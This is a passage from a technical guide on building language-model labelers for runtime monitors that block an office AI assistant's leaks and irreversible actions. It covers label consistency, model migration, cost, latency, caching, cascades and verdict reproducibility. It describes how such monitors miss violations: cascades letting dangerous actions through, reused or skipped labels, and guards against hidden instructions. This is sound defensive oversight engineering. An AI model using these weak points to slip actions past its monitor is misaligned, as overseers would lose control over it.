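This check can expose faulty labelers that repetition would miss. For example, a labeler that answers "no" to every question contradicts itself on every call. But passing the check doesn't prove that the labels are valid, because a labeler that calls every action reversible, however the operator words the question, also passes.

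The second question has to be the exact opposite of the first. Section 2 defines an action as `irreversible` if it exposes content to an outsider *or* makes a change that the user can't fully reverse, so the opposite is that it does *neither*. If the operator asks only whether the action can be undone, the labeler might answer "yes" to both questions about an email to a stranger without contradicting itself.

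Negation is a known weakness of language models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared questions that ask for a name, a letter or another short answer with negated versions of the same questions. Models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Five of them scored between 52.8% and 64.2% on negated prompts and at least 88.7% on positive ones. These figures don't predict a labeler's error rate, because a labeler normally uses a model with further training and chooses between two fixed answers. But they do support asking the positive question and reversing the answer in code.

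For `irreversible`, that would mean asking whether the action keeps content inside the company and leaves only changes the user can fully reverse. The operator should compare the labels from both versions with human labels before choosing one.

Even a correct judgment can produce the wrong label if "yes" is ambiguous. In answer to "Is this deletion not reversible?", one person might say "yes" to mean that it is reversible, and another to agree that it isn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found both uses in language models. For questions with a negated adjective, the average share of answers in which "yes" affirmed the adjective was 0.97 in English and 0.91 in French, but 0.21 in Chinese. An operator can avoid the ambiguity by having the labeler answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE instead of yes or no.

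The software that reads the answers must also interpret each one according to the question the labeler received. An earlier version of JudgeSense, which the researchers withdrew after review, contained one question whose answers had the opposite meaning. This made every model seem more sensitive to wording than it was.

### Rewording the text being labeled

Anand and colleagues produced some evidence about reworded text while training the small labeler described in section 3. They took 160 inputs from runs of MENTOR and had the coding agent Codex paraphrase each one three times. GPT-4.1 then labeled the paraphrases, and they kept the 441 whose label matched the original's. They don't report a percentage, but 441 of 480 is about 92%.

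The new labels on the other 39 paraphrases are not necessarily wrong. A paraphrase may have changed the meaning, for example by turning "I'd prefer business class" into "I need business class", and a new label could then be correct. GPT-4.1 might also have labeled some of the original texts differently on a second run. The researchers don't report a second run on the unchanged texts, so the 8% can't be divided among these causes.

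It's also unclear how many of the 160 original texts had an unstable label. The number could be as low as 13 (8%), if the 39 changes fell in groups of three, or as high as 39 (24%), if each fell on a different text. An operator could review a few difficult texts by hand, but would need a better labeler if almost a quarter had unstable labels.

For `to_outsider`, the operator could have someone write two new versions of each of 100 stored emails, leaving the recipients and facts unchanged. A second person should confirm that each version has the same meaning before the labeler sees it. The labeler should also label the original emails twice as a baseline. The set should include details that vary in practice but don't matter under the definition, such as a nickname in the greeting or a job title in the signature.

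### Names, snapshots and retirement

A provider may offer the same model under an alias, a general name that it can point to a newer model at any time, and as a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. For example, Anand and colleagues trained their small labeler starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where 2507 means July 2025.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran into the problem with aliases when they tried to test the same Claude models through direct requests and through agent software. The software's aliases for Sonnet and Opus pointed to a later generation than the one they had tested directly, so they could make the comparison only for Haiku. If the office assistant used an alias, its labels could change suddenly even if the operator edited nothing.

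A snapshot prevents that kind of change only while the provider runs it. Once the provider retires it, requests for it either fail or go to a successor. The operator then has to migrate, even if the labeler was working well. Retirement dates and notice periods differ between providers and can change, so the operator should check the current schedule before choosing a snapshot and plan the migration well before the retirement date.

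A new version can also require changes to the rest of the labeler. In JudgeSense, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any explicit temperature, so it ran at the provider's default while the other 24 models ran at zero. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had to loosen their answer parser because Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put extra spaces in its labels. They also had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked some of the texts to be judged. Any of these problems could leave a step of the office assistant's trace unlabeled.

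The old prompt may no longer be the best one either. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt, on yes-or-no judgments about 534 texts that one person had labeled. The best type of prompt depended heavily on the model.

### What changes between versions

Norman and colleagues ran several generations of the same model families on the same comparisons. The table shows how often each model agreed with the reference answer on MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences, and JudgeBench, which uses answers that are objectively right or wrong. Each pair appeared in both orders, and position bias is how far the share of comparisons won by the answer in one fixed position was from 50%.

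| Model | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.1% | 73.8% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 69.6% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 0.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 1.5 points |

The three large GPT models are almost equally accurate on MT-Bench, but the newest has nearly twice the position bias of the oldest. On JudgeBench, each is clearly better than the one before. Among the small models, GPT-5.4 mini is less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on both benchmarks. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer version will label `to_outsider` better, or that it will make the same kinds of mistakes.

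Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each judge 400 examples from three datasets, using five wordings of the question. Agreement between the two models was high on tasks with objective answers (κ = 0.82), lower on dialogue (0.68) and poor on summaries (0.25). The researchers conclude that summaries are equally hard for both models, but a low κ can't establish that, because one model may judge summaries well and the other badly, or one may be stricter. Since agreement between versions varied so much by task, the operator needs to test `to_outsider` and `irreversible` separately.

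### Why equal accuracy can hide different labels

Suppose the old and new versions each label 95% of calls correctly, so each is wrong on 5%. If both are wrong on the same calls, all their labels match, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If they are wrong on entirely different calls, their labels differ on 10% of calls. In general, if the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and both versions are wrong on a share *b* of calls, their labels differ on

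*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

If the errors are independent, *b* is 0.05 × 0.05, and the labels differ on 9.5% of calls. Two versions of one model probably share more errors than that, but we can't calculate how many from their accuracy figures alone. Given only those figures, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 could have disagreed on between 0.4% and 33.2% of the MT-Bench comparisons that those figures cover.

If a session has ten semantic labels, as in section 1, an average of one label per session would change at the maximum rate of 10%. Whether the verdict also changes depends on which label changes.

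### A migration test

A migration test runs both versions on a fixed set of stored inputs with human labels. The operator should keep each input exactly as the labeler received it, including that day's access register, because the correct answer may be different under today's register. Two people should label the calls using the operational definition, without seeing either version's labels.

The set needs a random sample of ordinary calls, to estimate how often labels will change in normal use. It also needs extra examples of rare or difficult calls, such as those involving mailing lists, public links and folders in a 30-day bin. The operator should report the two parts separately, because combining them will exaggerate the overall rate of change.

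The first test should change only the model. The operator runs each version twice with the same prompt, then compares how often the two versions disagree with how often each disagrees with itself. If the old version disagrees with itself on 1% of calls, the new version on 2%, and the two versions with each other on 5%, subtracting the average self-disagreement of 1.5% leaves 3.5 percentage points of change beyond ordinary variation. The operator can then adapt the prompt to the new model and repeat the test. Both tests must happen before the old snapshot is retired, because afterwards only its stored labels remain.

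The following invented result covers 400 calls labeled for `to_outsider`.

| Human label | Old version | New version | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| outsider | outsider | outsider | 52 |
| outsider | outsider | not outsider | 8 |
| outsider | not outsider | outsider | 2 |
| outsider | not outsider | not outsider | 4 |
| not outsider | not outsider | not outsider | 318 |
| not outsider | not outsider | outsider | 2 |
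| not outsider | outsider | not outsider | 8 |
| not outsider | outsider | outsider | 6 |

The old and new versions each make 20 errors, so both are 95% accurate, but they disagree on 20 labels. The old version misses 6 of the 66 messages to outsiders and raises 14 false alarms, while the new one misses 12 and raises 8. The new version is therefore probably worse for a rule against leaks, which a comparison of overall accuracy would not have shown.

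Only ten labels changed among the messages to outsiders, and eight of those changes were for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would be for the worse about 5% of the time. The operator should label more messages to outsiders before rejecting the new version. Deciding in advance how many extra misses are acceptable makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

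The table should also include calls that get no usable label. A refusal or an unreadable answer shouldn't count as "not outsider" just because the code found no "yes". In JudgeSense, one Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of requests in a task about choosing the more relevant passage, and another 22.4% of its answers were malformed.

The last part of the test is a review of borderline calls, including every call whose label differs between model versions, repeated runs or wordings of the question. Informed people can sort these calls by cause with the procedure from section 2. Some label changes will be corrections, so the new version shouldn't have to match the old one everywhere. If the operator edits the prompt to fix the calls under review, the final check needs calls that weren't used in the editing.

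### Freezing the model

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own server can keep the weights indefinitely, so a provider can't force them to switch models by retiring the one they use. If they also keep the software and hardware fixed, they can run the same labeler on an old trace years later.

Someone then has to maintain the server. Security updates, new drivers and replacement hardware can all change the arithmetic slightly (see section 4), so the operator should rerun the fixed set after each one. An old model may also stop working with newer server software, and the operator will eventually have to either keep outdated software or migrate anyway.

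Open-weight models aren't necessarily worse labelers. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss 120B was correct on 85.4% of JudgeBench items, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4. Biskupski and Kleber found that several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed well with their human labels, given a suitable prompt, while most models with 8 billion or fewer failed their first accuracy test. The larger models need expensive hardware. A fine-tuned small model is a cheaper option, but in one domain of MENTOR's tests it did worse than GPT-4.1, and untuned open models failed almost completely.

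Freezing also preserves the model's mistakes, and the office can still change. If the company adopts a new file-sharing tool next year, the frozen labeler will have to label calls unlike any in its test set. The operator still has to add new calls to the test set and check the labels regularly.

A hosted snapshot with a good migration test is probably better for an office that mainly wants to block risky calls as they happen, because the operator can move to a more accurate model when one appears. Self-hosting makes more sense if auditors may later ask the company to relabel old sessions with the original labeler.

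## What labeling costs in time and money

When the office assistant's operator uses a hosted model, the provider charges for each question sent to the model, and the assistant may have to wait for each answer before acting. The operator can reduce both the charges and the delay by sending fewer questions or by sending some of them later.

### The cost of one session

Providers charge one price for each token a model reads (input) and a higher price for each token it writes (output). The cost of labeling a session is

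calls × propositions × votes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The token counts are averages for one question, and "votes" is the number of times the labeler asks each question.

Suppose a session has 100 calls and the operator's rules now use six semantic propositions. The model answers one question per proposition for each call, or 600 questions in total. Each question has 1,500 input tokens, mostly definitions and the access register, and each answer has 5 output tokens. Anand and colleagues list GPT-4.1 mini at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. One question costs $0.0006 for input and $0.000008 for output, so all 600 cost about $0.36. With three votes per label, the total is about $1.09.

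Almost 99% of this cost is for input, and the operator sends much of the same text six times for each call. If the operator asks about all six propositions in one prompt, the session needs 100 prompts with 30 output tokens each and costs about $0.06. The saving would be smaller in practice because a prompt with six definitions is longer than one with a single definition, but even at 2,500 input tokens per prompt, the session would cost only $0.10. The operator should still test whether the answers influence each other (section 5).

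CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* gives current prices, checked against OpenAI's own list on October 10, 2026. The table uses them to calculate the cost of the same session.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | 600 separate questions | 100 combined prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $1.82 | $0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.36 | $0.06 |
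| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.69 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.09 | $0.02 |

A newer model isn't always cheaper. GPT-5.4 mini costs almost twice as much as GPT-4.1 mini in this example, while GPT-6 Luna costs a quarter as much.

Asking the labeler for a 200-token explanation with each label would raise the cost of the 600 questions with GPT-4.1 mini from $0.36 to $0.55. Giving it the whole session so far would raise the cost much more. If each call and its result add 300 tokens to the input of every later question, the average input is 16,350 tokens and the 600 questions cost about $3.90. Doubling the length of the session would nearly quadruple that cost. This is another reason to let code keep track of past events and give the labeler only what it needs for the current call.

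### What MENTOR's labels cost

The labeler in MENTOR costs much less than the example suggests. Anand and colleagues report the following averages, in US cents per test case.

| Domain | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| τ²-retail | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| τ²-airline | 0.20 | 0.97 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, labeling a whole Operations task costs about as much as one question in the example, and a retail task costs about as much as four. The cost is low mainly because MENTOR's labeler runs only on the task description and free-text tool outputs. The sessions are also short, averaging 2 to 10 proposed calls depending on the agent and domain.

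Anand and colleagues list the cost of their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B labeler as zero per test case. That is correct for provider fees but leaves out the cost of the server, so a company with few sessions might pay more to run its own small model than to use a hosted one. Translating the manual into rules is a separate cost, paid once per manual. The researchers used a $100-a-month Claude subscription for the translation, and $100 would also pay for GPT-4.1 labels on about 8,000 retail tasks.

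They also measured the average time per proposed tool call, including calls that the monitor blocked. The table shows these times in seconds for the Operations domain. MENTOR's prompt shield is the version that sends its decisions and advice to the agent as text. DynaGuard is the judge model from section 3. Progent uses a model to rewrite its access rules during the session.

| Agent | No monitor | MENTOR, prompt shield | DynaGuard | Progent |
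|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 3.01 | 30.70 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 34.47 |
| Qwen3 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 13.28 | 44.31 |
| Qwen3.6 | 18.96 | 29.12 | 65.25 | 54.21 |

MENTOR adds 0.14 seconds per call for the Llama 3.1 agent, averaged over all calls. Most of those calls probably needed no label, so a single label takes longer.

The timings for the slower agents are noisier. Qwen3 appears slightly faster with MENTOR than without it, while Qwen3.6 appears ten seconds slower. In τ²-airline, the Llama 3.1 agent took 2.12 seconds per call without a monitor and 1.00 with one. A labeler can't make the agent's model generate text faster, so probably either the agent made different calls in the two conditions or the server was busier in one of them.

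Time per call also doesn't account for changes in the number of calls. In Operations, the Llama 3.1 agent proposed an average of 4.8 calls per task without a monitor, 8.7 with MENTOR, 18.1 with DynaGuard and 5.0 with Progent. Multiplying by the time per call gives roughly 3, 6, 54 and 154 seconds per task. So MENTOR roughly doubles the time per task, although Anand and colleagues call its overhead negligible. Some of the extra calls are steps that the manual requires, and the agent's success rate in a single run rose from 26% to 61%.

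### How long a check takes

A guard model is trained to check an agent's inputs or actions for risks. A labeler for `to_outsider` checks for something different, but both read a call with some context and return a short answer. Several studies from 2026 report how long guard models take to do this.

*Safety Sentry* (2026) compared two guards on the same type of GPU. Llama Guard 3 8B wrote about 3 tokens per check and took 0.15 seconds. The paper's own guard wrote a decision with a reason, averaging 78 tokens, and took 1.57 seconds. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured three guards that write around 200 tokens per check. The paper's own guard took 0.60 seconds per check, which added 2.53 seconds per task, or about 7% of the total time.

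Classifiers that don't generate text can be much faster. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes a 142-million-parameter classifier that checks tool results for hidden instructions. It took a median of 39 milliseconds on one core of an ordinary CPU.

| Guard | Output tokens per check | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard classifier | none | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3 | 0.15 |
| StepGuard | 196 | 0.60 |
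| ShieldAgent-THU | 250 | 0.90 |
| TS-Guard | 222 | 0.92 |
| Safety Sentry | 78 | 1.57 |

The studies used different hardware, models and inputs, so the table gives only a rough range. Safety Sentry takes longer than StepGuard even though it writes fewer tokens.

The number of model calls often affects total time more than the speed of each call. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for robots in simulated tasks. Fixed rules took almost no time per task, and guards that made one call to a fine-tuned model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboGuard, which uses a model to turn safety rules into temporal logic for each scene, took 7.59 seconds. RoboSafe, which uses a model to reason about every small action, took 22.81 seconds.

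Coding agents show the same pattern. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to judge critical requests from an agent's tools to the operating system. The system made an average of 7.8 model decisions per task, which cost $0.0036 in total, or about $0.0005 each. That is close to the price of one question in the example above. The checks still raised the cost of a task by 38% and its duration from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, a similar system that made 63.7 model calls per task, added 364% to the cost and 356% to the time.

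The office assistant's labeler can send separate questions about one tool call in parallel. Six questions then take about as long as the slowest of them, but still cost six times as much as one.

### When a label can wait

A monitor can block a call only if, before the call runs, it has the labels that determine whether the call breaks a rule. If the assistant has read a confidential file, the monitor needs the `to_outsider` label before the next email is sent. If the user has not yet confirmed anything, it needs the `irreversible` label before a deletion runs. If either label comes later, the monitor can still report the violation and stop further calls, but it can't recover an emailed salary list or a deleted folder. By then, the assistant may also have taken further steps that depend on the forbidden call.

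A tool call can be labeled after it runs if someone can still undo the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that decides which actions a coding agent may take without asking its user. A model checks shell commands and web requests before they run, but edits to files inside the project skip this check because developers can review them later through version control.

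The model can label a tool's result only after the call, but it must finish before any later call that depends on the label, such as the flight booking that follows the distance check in section 3.

If a call can run before it is labeled, the labeler can work while the agent prepares its next step. In the Safety Sentry test, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step, or 375 seconds over 100 steps. Waiting for the labeler before each call would add 157 seconds. Running the labeler during the agent's next step would add almost no delay, because it would usually finish before the agent did. The labels would then be one call behind, which may be acceptable for editing a draft but not for sending emails.

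The operator could have the mail program hold each email for a few seconds. The assistant could keep working, and the monitor could still cancel the email if the label was "outsider". The operator would also need a default for labels that don't arrive in time, just as for "unknown" labels.

Labels also cost less when they can wait, as in an audit of finished sessions. According to CostBench, OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch processing and double for its Fast mode. With GPT-6 Luna, the 600 separate questions would cost about $0.05 in a batch and $0.18 in Fast mode.

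Waiting also gives the labeler more information, such as whether a deletion failed. StepGuard can check both proposed calls and finished sessions. It was correct on 84.8% of single steps and 83.0% of whole sessions, but these figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how much waiting improves accuracy.

### Caching

When a server reuses stored results for the opening of a prompt (see section 4), the provider may charge less for that part of the input. OpenAI bills each request as the sum of separate charges for ordinary input, cached input and output. For GPT-6 Luna, cached input costs $0.01 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of ordinary input.

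Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens are definitions and the access register, which are the same for every question that day. With GPT-6 Luna, caching them would reduce the cost of the 600 separate questions from about $0.09 to about $0.03, or a little more because OpenAI lists a separate price for writing to the cache. The operator must put the unchanging text first and the call after it. If the question comes last, several questions about the same call can also reuse the call's text.

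The operator can also cache labels. If the assistant writes to the bookkeeper eight times in one day, the software could query the model once about whether her address belongs to an outsider and reuse the answer. The later emails then add no labeling cost and the label stays the same for all eight, but if the first answer is wrong, all eight labels are wrong.

A cached label is safe to reuse only if everything that could change the answer is the same. For `to_outsider`, this includes the recipients, the day's register, the definition and the model version, so adding a recipient to an email means it needs a new label. Labels for `irreversible` are harder to reuse, because the same `delete_folder` call becomes irreversible if someone switches off the bin.

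Some systems use a model only to prepare a check and then cache the result. *VIGIL* (2026) describes one that uses a single model call to translate an agent's written instructions into formal rules. The whole process averages 4.38 seconds per trace, and the model call accounts for 92.5% of that. A company can store and reuse the rules, which leaves only the check itself, at 0.27 seconds. Caching works when the model only has to interpret the instructions, but the labeler for `to_outsider` has to interpret new text in each tool call.

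### Using a cheaper check first

A cascade sends every question to a cheap check and passes only some of them to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per question, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *s* of questions reaches it, the average cost per question is *c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂.

For example, the office labeler could ask GPT-6 Luna for a one-word answer and pass the 10% least certain cases to GPT-5.4 mini, which would write a 200-token explanation for each. The 600 questions would cost about $0.21, compared with about $1.20 if GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them. GPT-5.4 mini would account for more than half of the $0.21, so the share of cases it receives affects the total more than a further price cut for GPT-6 Luna would.

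The quick first check can run without a model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that starts with deterministic checks on where the values in a call came from, and uses a model for only 3.1% of decisions. This adds an average of 0.073 seconds per session, compared with 2.40 seconds when a model judges every action. However, each call that reaches the model is delayed by 1.2 seconds.

*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. Code approves calls that match a plan for the user's task, and a model reviews the rest. Across 200 AgentDojo tasks, this raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design from section 3, took 81.7 seconds because it calls a model repeatedly to write code.

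A cascade can also change which mistakes a labeler makes. Anthropic's auto mode runs one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-token answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reads the prompt again and reasons before answering. Only the last instruction changes, so most of the second prompt is cached.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% in a set of 1,000 artificial ones. The second stage can clear calls that the first stage flagged but can't block calls that the first stage allowed, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. In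 most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

For Rule A, missing an outsider could cause a leak, while a false alarm usually delays an email. The operator might therefore let the second stage clear a message only if code can find every recipient on the register. A small model in the first stage also needs its own accuracy test, since some small labelers did badly in section 3.

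### Labeling only what the monitor needs

The monitor's current state determines which labels can affect what it does next. Rule A depends on `to_outsider` only after the assistant has read a confidential file. Rule B depends on `irreversible` only until the user has confirmed something. Code determines `read_conf` and `confirmed` without a model, so the monitor can check these first and call the labeler only if the label could affect the result.

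In a session of 100 calls, labeling both semantic propositions at every step takes 200 labels. Suppose the user confirms at call 30 and the assistant reads a confidential file at call 60:

- For Rule B, the monitor needs `irreversible` for calls 1 to 29, which is 29 labels. At call 30 the rule is satisfied for good.
- For Rule A, it needs `to_outsider` for calls 61 to 100, which is 40 labels. Call 60 itself needs no label from the model, because a `read_file` call doesn't send anything.

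The total is at most 69 labels, about a third of 200, and gives the same verdicts as all 200 would. It may be lower, because labeling for a rule can stop once a call has violated it, and code can label calls that only read files. At $0.0006 per label, 69 labels cost about $0.04 and 200 cost $0.12.

If the first confirmation comes at call *c* and the first confidential read at call *r* of *n*, the two rules need at most (*c* − 1) + (*n* − *r*) labels. For the five-call session in section 1, this gives 2 + 4 = 6 labels instead of 10. The saving almost disappears if the assistant reads the salary list at call 1 and the user never confirms anything, because the monitor then needs up to 199 of the 200 labels.

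Skipped labels cause problems when someone checks old sessions against a new rule. Suppose the company later decides that nothing irreversible may happen after a confidential read. In the example, checking this rule requires the `irreversible` label for calls 61 to 100, but the labeler was never asked for it on any of them. The stored trace must therefore distinguish "not asked" from "false". If it lists only the true propositions at each step, as *L(i)* does, a skipped label looks the same as a false one, and the new rule would seem satisfied.

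The operator can add the 131 missing labels after the session, while the same model and the day's register are still available. This would cost about one cent at the batch price for GPT-6 Luna. The monitor would have the urgent labels in time, and a complete record would be available for future rules.

Whether a complete record is worth paying for depends on how often someone will use it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a model turns a long text into a structured record and code then looks up what the record contains. Building the record used 96,600 tokens for a text of about 6,000 tokens and 494,700 for one of about 32,000. The system recovered this cost after about 16 questions, compared with giving a model the full text for every question. An operator who expects to check old sessions against only one or two new rules may spend less by storing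 the labeler's inputs and requesting missing labels when a rule needs them, provided the model is still available.

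## When two runs count as giving the same temporal verdict

An auditor may ask the office assistant's operator to show that an old verdict wasn't an accident. The operator could rerun the monitor on the stored labels, relabel the session with the same labeler or a newer one, or give the assistant the same task again. People might call any of these "reproducing" the verdict, but one can give the same verdict when another doesn't.

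### Four meanings of "reproducible"

| Check | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | calls, results and labels | nothing that affects the verdict |
| Relabeling | calls, results and labeler | labels |
| Relabeling with a changed labeler | calls, results and the intended meaning of each proposition | prompt wording or model version, and so the labels |
| Rerunning the agent | task, tools and their starting data | calls, results and labels |

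The rule and the monitor are the same in every row. Each check lets more things vary than the one above it, so "the verdict stayed the same" covers more sources of variation further down the table. But passing a lower check doesn't always mean passing the ones above it. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential file in only one of 100 reruns of a task. The other 99 sessions satisfy Rule A whatever the labeler does, but the verdict on that one session could still change each time the operator relabels it.

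Replaying the same labels through a deterministic monitor should give the same verdict, but it's still a useful test for a damaged record or a bug in the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 483 recorded attacks through three monitors: MonPoly, VeriMon (a formally verified version of MonPoly's core), and the independently developed DejaVu. The attacks came from STAC, a benchmark in which each attack consists of several harmless-looking calls. All three monitors reported violations in the same 347 attacks.

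That result is not evidence about the labels, because all three programs read the same ones. In another test, the researchers tried four ways of assigning AgentDojo's tools to risk classes. Depending on the assignment, the rules fired on 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and flagged 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless sessions. At least 22 of the 123 harmless sessions therefore changed verdict between the assignment that flagged the fewest and the one that flagged the most. No model labeled anything in this test, and each assignment would pass a replay test perfectly.

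### The verdict as a random variable

When the operator relabels a session, some labels may change for the reasons in section 4. The monitor turns each new set of labels into a verdict, so a finished session gets the verdict "violated" with some probability *v*. Two independent relabelings agree on the verdict with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)², the same formula as for a single label.

The operator should report the distribution, for example "satisfied in 41 of 50 relabelings", instead of a single verdict or an agreement figure. Agreement doesn't show which verdict is more common, since it is 0.70 for both *v* = 0.18 and *v* = 0.82.

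Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have the same problem. Some assign rewards with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that changes state as propositions become true, much like a monitor. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), the labels are unreliable, so the software tracks a probability for every state instead of a single current state. After each step, it multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of each possible set of true propositions, and adds the product to the new probability of the state that the machine would enter next. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to calculate an expected reward.

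The method works for the Rule A monitor too. After the assistant reads the salary list, the state "confidential file read" has probability 1. Suppose the labeler then calls the recipient of the next message an outsider with probability 0.01. The probabilities become 0.99 for "confidential file read" and 0.01 for "violated". After a second such message, they are 0.9801 and 0.0199. The monitor never leaves "violated", so the probability of "violated" can't decrease.

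A probability attached to a temporal rule can also express uncertainty about the agent's future behavior. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe from now on, based on how often the agent moved from one state to another in earlier sessions. In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, and in 31 of 184 cases the next state had the stove on. The system intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Fixed tests determine the current state, unlike in the relabeling example, where the behavior is already on record and the uncertainty is about the labels.

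### Rule A and twenty internal messages

Suppose the assistant reads the salary list and then sends 20 messages, all to colleagues. For each message, the labeler wrongly answers "outsider" with probability 0.01, independently of its other answers. Two runs therefore agree on any one label with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98.

The session satisfies Rule A only if all 20 labels are "not outsider". The probability of that is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the verdict is "violated" in about 18% of relabelings. Two relabelings agree on the verdict with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70.

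The correct verdict is "satisfied", so 18% is also the error rate here. It rises with session length, and with 69 messages "violated" becomes the more likely verdict even though the assistant did nothing wrong.

A less accurate labeler can even give more repeatable verdicts. If the labeler wrongly answers "outsider" with probability 0.2 instead of 0.01, repeat agreement per label falls to 0.68. But almost every relabeling now contains at least one wrong "outsider", so the verdict is incorrectly "violated" 98.8% of the time, and two relabelings agree on the verdict with probability 0.98, far more often than at the lower error rate.

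Majority voting can reduce the 18% share of "violated" verdicts, and it works better on labels than on verdicts. The operator could ask for each label three times and give the monitor the majority answer, or relabel the whole session three times and take the majority verdict. Both require 60 questions, but voting on labels reduces the share to 0.6%, while voting on verdicts reduces it only to 8.7%. This is because two relabelings with mistakes on different messages both count as votes for "violated", whereas voting on each label would have removed both mistakes.

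### When labels change together

The labeler's mistakes may not be independent, for example if all 20 messages go to the same colleague or the labeler misreads the same line of the register each time. Suppose it labels all 20 messages correctly in 99% of relabelings and all 20 incorrectly in the other 1%. Repeat agreement per label is still 0.98, but the verdict is now "violated" in only 1% of relabelings, so agreement on the verdict returns to 0.98.

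An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If the assistant sends five messages to each of four colleagues, and the labels on messages to the same colleague change together, the session has four chances of a false alarm instead of 20.

| How wrong labels occur | Repeat agreement per label | Share of verdicts "violated" | Agreement on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% per message | 0.98 | 18% | 0.70 |
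| Together for each of four colleagues, 1% per colleague | 0.98 | 3.9% | 0.92 |
| Together for all 20 messages, 1% | 0.98 | 1% | 0.98 |
| Independently, 20% per message | 0.68 | 98.8% | 0.98 |

If each of 20 messages has a 1% error probability, the share of "violated" verdicts must be between 1%, the chance of one particular mistake, and 20%, the sum of all 20 chances. Measuring how often repeated runs agree on each label can't narrow that range. Ray gives the same warning about a formula for missed violations. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, the probability of at least one miss in *H* violations is 1 − (1 − β)^*H* only if the misses are independent. The upper limit of *H* × β holds without that assumption.

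Reusing a stored label for the same recipient, as suggested in section 6 to save money, makes that recipient's labels change together. This reduces false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss a leak completely. Suppose the assistant sends five messages to an outsider after the read, and the labeler misses an outsider with probability 0.1. The probability of missing all five is 0.00001 if the labels are independent, but 0.1 if one label is reused.

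Treating labels as independent can also make the monitor's state harder to track. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this with an agent that digs for gold in a grid. Each square either always yields gold or never does, but the labels are unreliable. A method that treated each label as independent was sensitive to errors in at least one test. A method that accounted for the squares not changing was significantly more robust.

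Because labels can change together, the operator should estimate the distribution of verdicts by relabeling whole sessions instead of multiplying probabilities measured on single labels. The estimate needs many relabelings, because even if 20 all give the same verdict, the other verdict could still have a probability of almost 14%.

### Which labels can change the verdict

A label is pivotal if reversing it alone would change the verdict. Software can find the pivotal labels by reversing each label in turn and rerunning the monitor, which requires no further calls to the model.

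Suppose the labeler gets every label right in the session with 20 internal messages. Each of the 20 `to_outsider` labels is then pivotal, because a single "outsider" label would change the verdict to a violation of Rule A. If the labeler wrongly calls one recipient an outsider, only that label is pivotal. If it wrongly calls two recipients outsiders, no label is pivotal, because correcting either one still leaves a violation from the other.

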